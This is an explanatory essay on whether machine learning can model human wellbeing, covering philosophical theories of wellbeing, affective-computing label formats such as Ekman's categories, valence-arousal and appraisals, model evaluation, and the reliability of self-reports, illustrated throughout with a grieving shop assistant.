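# Can machine learning model human wellbeing?

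## What it would mean to model wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers use the word more broadly than doctors do, and it may include health, pleasure, friendship or getting what one wants. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings. Machine learning methods let a computer find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers have used these methods since the 1990s to estimate emotions from faces, voices and bodily signals, and social scientists now use them to predict how satisfied people are with their lives. Whether any of this work models wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is and what "model" means.

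A shop assistant whose husband died six weeks ago smiles at customers because her job requires it. When her employer's survey asks how satisfied she is with her life, from 0 to 10, she marks a 7. A model trained on thousands of photographs of faces like hers would learn to tell a smile from a straight face, and one trained on thousands of these surveys would learn which sorts of people tend to mark a 7. The photographs don't show her grief, and the survey reflects it only as far as it changed her answer. That answer may still be honest, since she could feel dreadful and yet judge her life a good one because she thinks she had a good marriage and has good children.

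The smile half of this story resembles a real system. In July 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain AEON announced that it was using a system called "Mr Smile" across its 240 shops (Lu, 2024, *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles, speech tones*). The system draws on more than 450 elements, including facial expression and the loudness and tone of greetings, and has game-like features that encourage staff to beat their own scores. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* describes it as a training tool that marks clerks out of 100. A clerk in mourning could score 95, and that score would suit AEON's purposes, because the company wants consistent service and smiling on request is part of it. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as evidence of her wellbeing.

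### Four senses of modelling

Someone who claims to model wellbeing could be claiming any of four things.

One way to model wellbeing is to predict what people report. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, turned facts about each person, such as sex, age, education, employment and health, into a short description, and asked four language models to guess that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each guess is easy to check against the person's survey answer, whether or not that answer reflects how they feel.

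Estimating the state behind the report is a harder job. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, treat a reported score as a mixture of an underlying state and error, where the error comes from such things as a passing mood or the wish to look good. In symbols, r = s + e. The dataset contains only r, and the researcher wants s. The same gap opens between a state and a signal such as a smile, and a little arithmetic shows how wide it can be. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a given assistant is grieving. At the till she smiles at 95 per cent of customers when she is content and at 90 per cent when she is grieving. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability, then gives:

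P(grieving, given a smile) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29

The smile changes the estimate by one percentage point. Among friends, she might smile 60 per cent of the time when content and 10 per cent of the time when grieving. The same smile there would lower the probability of grief to about 7 per cent, and a better camera would not change either estimate.

A model can also represent how feelings relate to one another. For example, it can represent that grief is closer to loneliness than to boredom, that relief tends to follow fear, and that rage and terror are both unpleasant and highly activated. Researchers encode these relations in several ways, such as by placing each feeling on scales of valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). A system could represent these relations very well and still contain no information about the shop assistant.

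Finally, modeling a feeling might mean having it. A cardiologist can model a heart attack without suffering one, and work on emotion recognition rarely aims to do more than model feelings in this way. However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems already have wellbeing.

A model can easily achieve one of these without another. If the survey model outputs a 7 for the assistant, it has predicted her report perfectly, but anyone who takes that 7 as an estimate of her mood that week is badly wrong.

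### What wellbeing might be

How hard it is to model wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is. Following Derek Parfit, philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The emotional-state and life satisfaction views are primarily theories of happiness, meaning a state of mind, and it takes a further argument to connect happiness in that sense to a life that goes well.

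Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists only of feeling, so a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Jeremy Bentham's version, in which the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. One could then write a person's wellbeing as W = ∫ v(t) dt, where v(t) is how pleasant life feels at moment t, with negative values for pain. A model would need to measure this private feeling at every moment, on a scale that has a true zero and equal steps and means the same for different people. The formula may also be too simple. Critics doubt that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo share a single quality of pleasantness, and John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in kind, so that no amount of a lower pleasure can equal them in value. The best-known objection to hedonism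 is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked while they lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. The objection is serious but not decisive. If hedonism is right despite it, modelling wellbeing is as hard as it could be, because a model would have to capture inner feeling and nothing else.

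The philosopher Daniel Haybron defends an emotional-state view, on which happiness is a person's whole emotional condition. The pleasure of eating a cracker is too shallow to count, but tendencies the person is not feeling at the moment do count, such as a propensity for relaxed or cheerful moods (Haybron, 2022, *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) illustrates the difference from hedonism with a deeply distressed person who keeps busy enough to have a mostly pleasant time, apart from tearful breakdowns in the odd quiet moment. A hedonist might have to call that person happy, but Haybron would not. Although happiness on this view is still mostly a matter of feeling, even a perfect reading of one moment would not be enough to measure it, because a tendency shows itself only over weeks and in varied circumstances. Deep emotional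 conditions are easier to detect in one respect, since they affect behaviour and the body in many ways, while passing pleasures often leave no trace.

On the life satisfaction view, happiness is a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole. This theory best suits a model that learns from surveys, because an honest answer to the survey question is almost the same thing as the happiness being measured. The judgement may depend very little on how the person feels. An artist who suffers constantly can affirm her life without reservation. But the judgement can also be rather arbitrary. People value many things that have no common measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness points out that someone weighing the ups and downs of their life could reasonably rate it either a four or a seven. The same person may be highly satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after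 a school reunion without being wrong on either occasion. A cancer patient may become more satisfied than before the diagnosis while believing that he is worse off. A model could predict all these answers correctly and still be poor at identifying whose life is going well.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Economists had a practical reason to prefer these theories, because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices can be observed and seem to reveal preferences. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything about it. Machine learning has plenty of data on choices, but that data doesn't identify which desires count towards wellbeing. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving for itself every morning, with a free supply for life. A record of the addict's choices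 would show one satisfied desire after another. To exclude such cases, desire theorists give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed. Logs of purchases and clicks don't contain those desires.

Objective list theories name things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as knowledge, friendship or the use of human capacities. On such a view, a contented couch potato is not doing well. A model could check for many of these goods from observable facts about a person's life. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder, because it takes reflective judgement that no dataset can supply. Feelings also often remain part of the account. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list begins with positive emotion, and hybrid theories count friendship or knowledge as a benefit only when the person also enjoys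 it or wants it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that all the major theories make a person's welfare depend at least partly on their mental life. A model of wellbeing would therefore have to take account of people's minds, but how much it would have to capture differs between theories. A model that perfectly predicted life satisfaction scores would come close to modelling wellbeing itself on one theory, but would capture only a rough proxy for it on another.

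### How a model learns, and how to tell whether it has

Most systems in this field use supervised learning. Engineers collect many examples, each pairing an input with a label, the answer they want the model to give. The program predicts the label for each example, adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats. Gold and Gross (2022), in *Deploying machine learning to improve mental health*, describe a typical case, a study of depression by the MIT engineer Rosalind Picard and the psychologist Paola Pedrelli. The 48 patients enrolled at the time wore wristbands for 22 hours a day over 12 weeks, while their phones logged calls, texts and location. Every week a clinician assessed their symptoms. Picard said the team wanted to see how well the algorithm "predicts the labels given by the doctors". These are observer labels, because someone other than the patient supplies them.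 The patients' own ratings would have been first-person labels. The choice matters because a model that reproduces the clinicians' labels perfectly will also miss whatever the clinicians miss.

A model can do well on its training examples simply by memorising them, so researchers test it on data that it has not seen. Oparina and colleagues, who worked with surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, trained their models on 80 per cent of each sample and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. They scored the results by R-squared, the share of the differences between people's scores that the predictions account for:

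R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average for everyone)

Always guessing the average scores about 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. With the standard variables in such research, such as age, income, health and marital status, plain linear regression scored 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the country. Gradient boosting, the best machine learning method, scored 0.13 to 0.14. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. When Oparina and colleagues gave the models nearly everything in the surveys, up to about 450 variables, gradient boosting's score rose to between 0.24 and 0.32, a much larger gain than the change of algorithm had produced.

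Those figures are easy to overrate, because an R-squared of 0.3 cuts the typical error by only about 16 per cent compared with predicting the average for everyone. A model that beats the average may still do no better than a simple formula. In a smaller study from July 2026, *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, linear regression matched the best of five other algorithms on happiness, with an R-squared of about 0.15, and came first on life satisfaction, with 0.13.

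A model also can't realistically be expected to reach 1, because people who answer the same life satisfaction question twice do not always give the same answer. Oparina and colleagues take the correlation between the two answers, 0.59, as the upper limit for any model, or the noise ceiling. By that standard, 0.3 is about half of what is achievable. But this ceiling applies to predicting reports, which can be consistent and still inaccurate. If the shop assistant rates herself two points too high every time she is asked, her exaggeration counts as part of what the model should predict.

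### Affective computing

The field that applies such methods to emotion takes its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report by Picard, then at the MIT Media Lab. The report defined the subject as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalled being inspired partly by a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes, whose machine recorded how people pressed a button while expressing joy, anger or reverence. Reviewers rejected her first papers, and one suggested that an article of hers would suit an in-flight magazine, according to PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?*. Her 1997 book, also called *Affective Computing*, drew others into the field. The book added one word to the report's definition, requiring the influence on emotions to be deliberate.

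Picard's 1995 report is more cautious than its reputation might suggest. It separates a person's emotional state from the emotional experience, which the person consciously perceives, and from the expression, which is all that others can observe. Her proposed model has hidden states, such as interest, distress and joy. Each state has some probability of giving way to each of the others, and some probability of producing a given tone of voice. An algorithm works out which sequence of states would best explain a series of voice recordings. Picard defined "recognizing emotions" as measuring behaviour that corresponds "with high probability" to an underlying emotion, so she was claiming that a computer could estimate the state, not that it would share it. She also thought it unnecessary to find patterns that hold for all people. A computer could instead learn one person's habits in contexts it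 could detect, and might in time learn to give less weight to a shop assistant's smile at the till.

Whatever the signal and whatever the theory of wellbeing, systems of this kind share a structure:

feeling → report or signal → label → model → score → goal

The assistant's grief, or part of it, shows up as a 7 on a form, a smile or a run of bad nights. Somebody chooses which of these to record and what to call it, and this becomes the label. The model learns to predict the labels of new people, and its output is a score. Each step can lose information that later steps cannot recover. If the assistant is labelled "happy" because she smiled, more data of the same kind will only make the model more confident in that label. At the last step, a manager, a company or a government adopts the score as a goal and tries to raise it. People then try to influence the score as well as reading it. For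 example, an assistant who wants a better mark from "Mr Smile" can practise smiling in front of a mirror.

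## How a feeling is turned into data

Suppose the shop assistant had nursed her husband at home through a four-year illness. A few weeks after the funeral, she sleeps through the night for the first time since he fell ill. She wakes relieved that nobody needed her at three in the morning. Then she notices the relief and feels guilty, because it seems to mean that she is glad he is gone. Both feelings come and go for the rest of the day.

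Anyone who wants a model to learn from a feeling has to decide what a label looks like before collecting any data. It could be a word from a list, a pair of numbers, or a description of what happened and why it mattered to the person. Each choice depends on a theory of what emotions are, and psychologists don't agree on one. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, declined to pick a theory when it published a format for emotion data. In *Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0*, Baggia, Pelachaud and colleagues (2014) wrote that any attempt to standardise emotions with a fixed set of terms is "doomed to failure", since scientists cannot agree on how many emotions are relevant or what to call them. Their standard lets users supply their own vocabularies instead. It is a good place to test the theories because it turns each one into specific fields that someone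 has to fill in.

### A word from a list

The American psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that people everywhere share a few basic emotions, each with its own facial expression. His best-known list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a 1969 study, Ekman and two colleagues began with 3,000 photographs of faces, kept those that seemed to show only one emotion, and asked people in several countries to match each one to a word from the list. Campolo explains in *Labels and Emotions* that the theory suited engineers well because a supervised model has almost the same task, taking in a photograph and putting out a word. In 1992 Ekman and a group of computer scientists described how a neural network might learn to do this.

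Campolo argues that the technology then changed how people understood the theory. A model's success at predicting the labels doesn't show that they correspond to real causes beneath the face, though it tempts the model's builders to conclude that they do. A model could also learn to sort wines into "cheerful" and "gloomy" if the tasters agreed closely enough.

Ekman's list contains neither relief nor guilt. A coder who had to pick one word for the widow's morning would probably write "sadness", which is what people expect of widows and is not exactly false. *Vocabularies for EmotionML* (Ashimura, Baggia and colleagues, 2014) collects five lists of categories, and none has both words. One list of 24 emotions includes guilt but not relief. Another, by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins (1988), includes relief and remorse. But in their theory people feel relief when something they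 feared does not happen, and what this woman feared most did happen, for which their list has a separate entry, "fears-confirmed". Strictly, she could be relieved only that the further years of illness she had been dreading would not come. Users of EmotionML can write their own list, but they cannot take relief from one list and guilt from another within a single annotation.

Having both words on the list would not be enough if she could choose only one. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* treats answering such a question as a decision in which the person compares how well each option fits. If relief fits her state with a strength of 0.55 and guilt with a strength of 0.50, she picks relief, and the data doesn't include her guilt. Storing a number for each word, which EmotionML allows, would record both feelings and their intensities, but not that the guilt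 was about the relief.

### Two coordinates

The psychologist James Russell described feelings by their position on two scales, valence and arousal. If both scales run from −1 to +1, the widow's relief might sit at (0.6, −0.4), pleasant and calm, and her guilt at (−0.6, 0.2), unpleasant and slightly activated. EmotionML accepts only one value per scale in each annotation, so a coder who wants a single record of the morning might average them:

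((0.6 − 0.6) / 2, (−0.4 + 0.2) / 2) = (0, −0.1)

A person waiting for a bus would have about the same coordinates as the widow. The difference between them is lost because the model treats pleasant and unpleasant as opposite ends of one scale. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions* describes a rival model by David Watson and Auke Tellegen, in which positive and negative affect are independent. On their scales, the widow could score high on both and the person at the bus stop low on both. The choice between the two models determines whether a dataset can represent mixed feelings.

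People can give coordinates quickly, researchers can compare them across languages, and they can vary smoothly over time. EmotionML allows a continuous trace in place of a single value, so a sufficiently detailed record could show the widow moving back and forth between the two points. A trace of valence also supplies the values that Bentham's version of hedonism adds up. But two numbers cannot separate fear from anger, which are both unpleasant and activated, so many researchers add a third scale for how much control the person feels. Adding more scales of this kind would still not record what a feeling is about, and Russell acknowledged that his model is too limited to describe a full emotional episode.

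There is some evidence that people's knowledge of emotions is organized like a map. The brain-imaging study *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* used participants' ratings of valence and arousal to place faces and phrases on a plane. It reports a grid-like code for this knowledge in a region at the front of the brain, which supports using coordinates to model how feelings relate to one another.

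### Twenty-seven categories with blurred edges

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how many categories are needed to describe the emotions people report. For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), they collected reactions to 2,185 short videos. Some viewers said yes or no to each of 34 emotion words. Others rated the videos on 14 scales, including valence, arousal and safety. Cowen and Keltner found that they needed at least 27 independent patterns of answers to explain the emotions that viewers of the same video consistently reported. The categories also shade into one another, so a series of videos can lead from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust without a clear border.

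In the same study, the words viewers chose for a video predicted most of the variation in ratings on the 14 scales, but the ratings left much of the word choice unexplained. Cowen and Keltner concluded that categories such as awe are basic to how people report their experience, and that valence and arousal cannot replace them.

Barrett and several colleagues objected that the analysis could only confirm categories that the researchers had supplied. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that their algorithm estimates the number of dimensions from the data and does not test a grouping chosen in advance. That is true of the algorithm, but the viewers in that part of the study could only answer yes or no to 34 words, so no analysis of their answers could have found a thirty-fifth category. This limit is less worrying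 because other viewers chose from a much longer list of words. Emotion words may also have outperformed ratings such as arousal partly because people spend their whole lives learning to use the words consistently and almost never practise rating their arousal.

The 34 words listed in Medical Xpress' *Emoji fans take heart* (2017) describe the widow's feelings better than Ekman's categories do, because they include both relief and guilt. Guilt is not among the final 27, probably because a clip lasting a few seconds seldom gives viewers anything to feel guilty about, whereas the widow's guilt depends on four years of her own life.

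Reading the numbers as one person's feelings can also be misleading. In the version of the data that *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* reanalysed, each video has a score from 0 to 1 for each word, which is the share of viewers who chose it. Suppose ten people watch a video about a widow, and relief and guilt both score 0.5. Five viewers may have felt only relief and the other five only guilt, or five may have felt both at once and the other five neither. A model trained on these averages cannot distinguish people who feel both emotions at once from an audience split between them.

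### What the event meant to her

Appraisal theories start from the event instead of the feeling. The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed that people's emotions depend on how they judge an event, including how new and pleasant it is, how it affects their goals, who caused it, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their standards.

Scherer's checks require two records for the widow's morning because she is reacting to two things. The first is the end of the illness. It scores low on suddenness, and its score for helping her goals depends on the goal. It ended her husband's pain and let her sleep, but it also took away the person she most wanted to keep. The second is her own relief. She caused it, so it scores high on "agent-self", and it conflicts with her idea of a good wife, so it scores low on "self-compatibility". A model could infer from those two scores that she feels something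 like guilt, even if nobody had ever used the word.

This format keeps much of the meaning that the others drop and, unlike a position on two scales, it can also help predict what would change the feeling. If a friend convinced her that many carers feel relieved and that relief doesn't show a lack of love, her relief would clash less with her standards and so, on this theory, she would feel less guilty.

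The numbers are hard to get. No camera can record what she thinks a good wife would feel, so somebody has to ask her or guess. EmotionML has fields for what triggered an emotion and what it is aimed at, but each field holds a link to something like a video clip or a file describing an event. Her relief would be in such a file only if she told someone about it. Even a complete set of appraisals would explain why she feels guilty without describing how the guilt feels.

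### No fixed pattern

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, rejects the assumption, encouraged by the simpler formats, that each emotion has a typical pattern for a machine to find. Her theory of constructed emotion holds that people construct an emotion by using learned concepts to make sense of their bodily sensations in a particular situation. Instances of the same emotion can have little in common physically. One angry person might enjoy the feeling and prepare to attack, while another feels miserable and defeated. Barrett bases her argument partly on how much facial movements vary within a single emotion.

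Suppose the widow is standing in the kitchen, where her husband's medicines are still on the shelf, with a tight chest and heavy limbs. She could experience this as guilt, grief or the start of a cold. If Barrett is right, a dataset that pairs a heart rate with the word "guilt" leaves out most of what made the feeling guilt. The closest to a suitable format would be a long record of one person's body, surroundings and own words, with the emotion word as one more piece of evidence. Picard made a similar proposal in 1995, that a computer should learn one person's habits in particular contexts. Such long records are expensive to collect and hard to compare between people.

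In their usual forms, the five formats would preserve the following parts of the widow's morning:

| Format | Mixture | Object | Intensity | Time course | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One basic emotion word | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Valence and arousal | Averaged away | Lost | Partly kept | Kept in a trace | Lost |
| Yes or no to 34 words | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Only what the words convey |
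| Appraisals | Kept, in two records | Kept | Partly kept | Kept if repeated | Mostly kept |
| Long personal record | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | As far as she can express it |

### Picard's weather

Picard discussed the problem of labels in 2003, in a reply to criticisms of affective computing that the researcher Eva Hudlicka had written as a devil's advocate. Picard borrowed the psychologist Jerome Kagan's comparison of emotion to weather. "Weather" is a general word for changing relations among wind, humidity, temperature, air pressure and rain. Occasionally these combine into something distinctive, such as a blizzard or a tornado, and Kagan likened intense fear, joy and anger to such storms. Most of the time the same quantities vary without producing anything so extreme. Meteorologists study how the quantities are related and name the patterns they find.

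Picard therefore expected machines to recognise the storms at least as well as people can label them, because sensors can measure the emotional counterparts of temperature and pressure, and algorithms can learn which combinations make a storm. She did not expect machines to match human labels for the states in between, because most of those states may have no human labels. People say that it's an "ok day" or "partly cloudy", and she thought that reporting someone's state as "not so great" would sometimes be enough. A computer could name any state it could represent, but the names would matter little unless they served a purpose. Her group had therefore turned from emotions like joy and anger to distinguishing people's state when a computer is working well from their state when it is annoying them. Each of those states may mix several emotions, but a machine can still respond usefully if the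 mixture shows itself in a distinctive way.

The label "not so great" would accurately describe a widow's morning. It would be enough information for a phone to hold back a cheerful notification, but a bereavement counsellor would need to know much more about how she felt.

Hudlicka's criticisms concerned both the data and the theory. People express emotion through many channels, but some, such as blood chemistry, are out of reach, and others barely distinguish one emotion from another. Expression also varies so much from person to person that Hudlicka saw little hope of recognizing emotion accurately. Picard answered that computers need only match people, who are not very good at this either. She invited readers to write down the emotional state of the next person they saw, and pointed out that many people cannot name their own. Differences between people also matter less when a machine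 studies one person for a long time, as her group had done with bodily sensors over several weeks. Partial success can still be useful, too. Dogs often seem to notice that their owner has had a bad day, presumably without a sophisticated model of emotion, and a computer that can converse can ask how things are going.

Hudlicka also argued that nobody was close to a valid model of emotion, because researchers had made little progress in modelling ordinary thought, most of the data came from artificial laboratory settings, and theorists disagreed about the mechanisms. Existing models, she added, used stereotyped personalities unlike any real person's. Picard replied that machine vision had faced similar problems. Engineers had built useful vision systems without anyone fully understanding human sight, and engineers and vision scientists had learned from each other. She also thought that researchers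 could make progress by modelling what emotions do, even where their chemistry was poorly understood. Her colleague Cynthia Breazeal was working on internal warning systems for an expensive robot that could move in 61 different ways. Like fear in animals, these systems would help the robot avoid movements that might damage it.

The comparison with vision is weaker than it seems. If a vision system mistakes a cup for a bowl, anyone who looks at the table can see the mistake. Builders can't check a system's reading of the widow's guilt this way, so it could be wrong about people like her for years without their finding out. Picard's reply works better for the uses she had in mind, such as making software less frustrating, because a designer can at least check whether people swear at it less.

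### Emotion between people

The weather analogy assumes that there is a state to measure before anyone describes it. *How emotion is made and measured* (Boehner, DePaula and colleagues, 2007) objects to the same assumption in affective computing. It argues that the field treats emotion as information inside a person, which a system can extract and pass on without loss. The paper holds instead that people partly make their emotions in dealing with one another, using meanings from their culture, and that they work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react.

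Boehner and colleagues take their main example from the anthropologist Catherine Lutz, who studied daily life on Ifaluk, an atoll in the Pacific. People there feel *song*, which Lutz translates as "justifiable anger". Someone who takes more than a fair share at a communal meal, shirks group work or fails to show respect to elders may provoke *song* in others. Adults tell boisterous children that their behaviour might make people *song*. *Song* holds the community together by enforcing its rules, whereas Westerners tend to regard anger as antisocial. Boehner and colleagues argue that nobody could experience *song* without having absorbed the community's rules, and that Western anger depends just as much on a culture's sense of when anger is appropriate.

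Most of the formats would lose what is distinctive about *song*. On Ekman's list it would count as anger, and on Russell's scales it would be hard to tell from fury at a slow computer. Scherer's checks do better, because they include whether an act fits social norms, but they would miss how *song* helps uphold those norms. Still, the example shows more about emotions in the wider sense than about feelings. Lutz herself separated bodily feeling from the cultural meanings that inspire and make sense of it. An islander who is *song* and a Londoner who is angry might have the same racing heart and unpleasant sensation.

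Boehner and colleagues want systems to help people interpret and experience their own emotions, instead of naming the emotions for them. They compare two tools for adding feeling to written messages. FAIM films the writer's face, classifies it as one of seven states (happy, surprised, agreeing, disagreeing, confused, indecisive or neutral) and shows the recipient a matching cartoon. None of the seven resembles grief. EmoteMail places black-and-white photographs of the writer beside the paragraphs of an email and uses colour to show how long each paragraph took to write. If the widow wrote to her sister, the sister might notice that two lines about sleeping well had taken ten minutes and call her, and the two women would work out what the delay meant.

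Boehner and colleagues apply the same preference when they judge success. Some of them had helped to build Miro, a display that turned office workers' survey answers about their mood into a moving abstract painting. It failed to transmit the information because people misread it, but they often did so together. One person told another that it was showing stress over grant deadlines, which was wrong but got the two of them talking about the mood of the office. The researchers found that conversation more valuable than a correct reading.

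Picard can accept much of this. She had already allowed that most states have no name and that machines should sometimes ask. Boehner and colleagues even cite a paper she co-wrote in connection with EmoteMail. Differences between cultures call for local labels and more data about context, which her approach can use. It can also represent a feeling that changes in conversation. If s(t) is the widow's state at a given moment and u(t) is what other people and machines are saying to her, then

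s(t + 1) = f(s(t), u(t)) + random variation

This only adds an input to the hidden states of Picard's 1995 model.

It is much harder for Picard to accept that what someone feels may not be settled until somebody asks. Before her sister rings, the widow may have only a vague, unpleasant feeling. It may become guilt if her sister says that of course she feels guilty, or tiredness if her sister says that she must be worn out. Software that tells the widow she feels guilty could likewise bring on the guilt, and its label would then look accurate, whereas a barometer cannot cause a storm by predicting one. Picard's view holds up well for emotional storms such as panic, which happen whether or not anyone names them. Boehner and colleagues have the better argument for the partly cloudy states, which by Picard's own account are most of them.

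Their alternative has a similar weakness, though. They approve of systems in which users act out an emotion they don't have and gradually come to feel it. If no answer counts as correct, it is hard to tell when such a system has misled someone, or to compare one person with another, as a doctor or a government would want to.

In practice, both approaches depend on asking people how they feel. Boehner and colleagues point out that researchers first accept a bodily measure because it agrees with what people report, and later treat the reports as less reliable than the measure. But *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* argues that people often answer questionnaires from general beliefs about themselves and from what their culture approves of, and so describe how they think they feel or how they wish to be seen. For example, a widow who feels relieved might not tick "relieved"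 on a questionnaire if she believes that good wives don't feel that way.

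## Self-reports as the standard of truth

Suppose the widow does leave "relieved" unticked, even though she feels relieved. A model with access to her sleep records and her messages to her sister correctly predicts her relief. Researchers who score the model against her questionnaire will count this prediction as an error. To discover that the model was right, they would need other evidence, such as a later conversation in which she admits to the relief.

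Most research on feelings also relies on self-reports. When Picard read the literature on emotion in the 1990s, she found that almost everyone measured emotion with questionnaires while knowing that the answers were unreliable. Work on language models still depends on what people say about themselves. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tests how well these models recognise 251 emotions in writing, and it treats the writers' own descriptions of their emotions as the correct answers.

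Brain scans and blood tests also rely on self-reports to show that they measure happiness. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) point out that anyone who claims to have located happiness in the brain has already assumed that the reported numbers mean something. For example, people who call themselves happy tend to have more electrical activity in the left forebrain. In *What Can We Learn From Happiness Surveys?*, the philosopher Edward Skidelsky accepts that such a finding ties the reports to something real, but he notes that this could be a tendency to answer questionnaires optimistically rather than happiness.

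When a model's prediction disagrees with a self-report, the self-report is treated as correct by default. Showing that a model is more accurate than the self-reports it was trained on requires evidence from another source.

### The case against introspection

In *Do we know how happy we are?*, Haybron argues that serious mistakes about one's own feelings may be widespread. Some are errors of memory, but he thinks people also misjudge what they feel now. In one of his examples, which Bramble (2019) discusses at length in *Unknown pleasures*, someone working near a noisy refrigerator stops noticing the whine. When the compressor cuts out, she relishes the silence and realises that she has a headache and that the noise has been spoiling her afternoon. If she had been surveyed ten minutes earlier, she would have said she felt fine. Haybron thinks that moods are especially easy to miss, so self-reports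 of happiness may be unreliable if, as he believes, happiness is largely a matter of mood.

Philosophers disagree about whether the woman's answer would have been wrong. Fred Feldman holds that she did not consciously experience the whine until it began to fade and caught her attention, so she had nothing unpleasant to report. Chris Heathwood replies that she must have been aware of it in some weak sense, or she could not have noticed it stop. Bramble thinks that she may have been wholly unaware of a real pain, and that her relief is evidence of one, because relief reliably follows pain. Bramble's inference is reasonable, but no sensor could confirm it, because Feldman already accepts that the noise was causing vibrations in her ears and perhaps electrical activity in her nerves, and denies only that she felt anything.

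Experiments run into the same difficulty. Nautilus' *You Can Have Emotions You Don't Feel* describes 2004 work by the psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge, who looked for situations in which an emotion has its usual effects on people who report no feeling. The emotion could have produced no feeling, in which case the reports were accurate, or people could have had a feeling and failed to notice it. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* compares this failure to mind-wandering, in which a reader is conscious of a daydream for some time before realising she has stopped following the book.

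The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007) that most people are bad at describing their current experience, even when they are calm and paying attention. He asks whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes felt in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether anger feels like anything beyond bodily arousal. Few people can answer these questions as confidently as they can say how many wheels a car has.

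But these questions are harder than any on a survey. Someone who can't say where in her body she feels joy may still know that she isn't miserable. Schwitzgebel's other example is more damaging to self-reports, because it concerns something a survey would ask. His wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He denies it, sincerely looks for the anger and doesn't find any. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, and that his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

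Some people have lasting trouble identifying their feelings, which psychologists call alexithymia. Their mistakes may hardly affect the results of a large survey, since they are a small part of the total. But a phone app trained on one such person's answers would learn mostly from mistakes, so its designers would need some way to check those answers.

Skidelsky adds that people misjudge their happiness because it involves more than what they feel at the moment. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga is acutely unhappy when her fiancé dies, but she is cheerful by nature and soon recovers. If she had filled in a happiness questionnaire that week, her answers would have been too gloomy. Skidelsky also imagines a man on a positive-thinking course who repeats that his life is improving until he says so spontaneously. The man rates his happiness 8 out of 10, but in sober moments he doesn't believe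 that his life is improving, and Skidelsky doubts that he is really happy.

### What reports predict

Skidelsky nevertheless thinks that people are generally reliable judges of their happiness. Defenders of surveys often add that individual errors cancel out in a large sample, but this is true only of random errors. If most widows hide their relief, surveying more widows will not reveal it.

Kaiser and Oswald provide better evidence for trusting self-reports. Since nobody can check a feeling directly, they compared people's ratings with what those people did afterwards. They used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. The less satisfied people were, the more likely they were to have moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the following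 year, and the relationship was close to a straight line. People therefore seem to use the numbers fairly consistently, even though nobody has defined a unit of satisfaction.

In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education, marital status and region. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in the United Kingdom, the R-squared was 0.177 with the satisfaction score and 0.173 with the facts. The difference was larger for changing jobs there (0.044 against 0.020). The satisfaction score was the worse predictor in one of the three comparisons on housing and two of the three on hospital stays.

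These results make it very hard to argue that the numbers are meaningless. They are weaker evidence that people know how they feel. The analysis compares each person's answers with their own average over the years, so it would not detect someone who rates everything two points too high every year. The questions were also about specific things, such as a job or a house. A person may know that she wants to leave her job and still not notice the background anxiety that Haybron describes.

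### Could a sensor overrule a person?

In 2010 Picard wrote that objective information about emotions "carries much more power than self-reported subjective feelings". The story that leads up to this quote suggests that Picard was not claiming that sensors can identify people's emotions better than people themselves can, although the quote sounds that way on its own.

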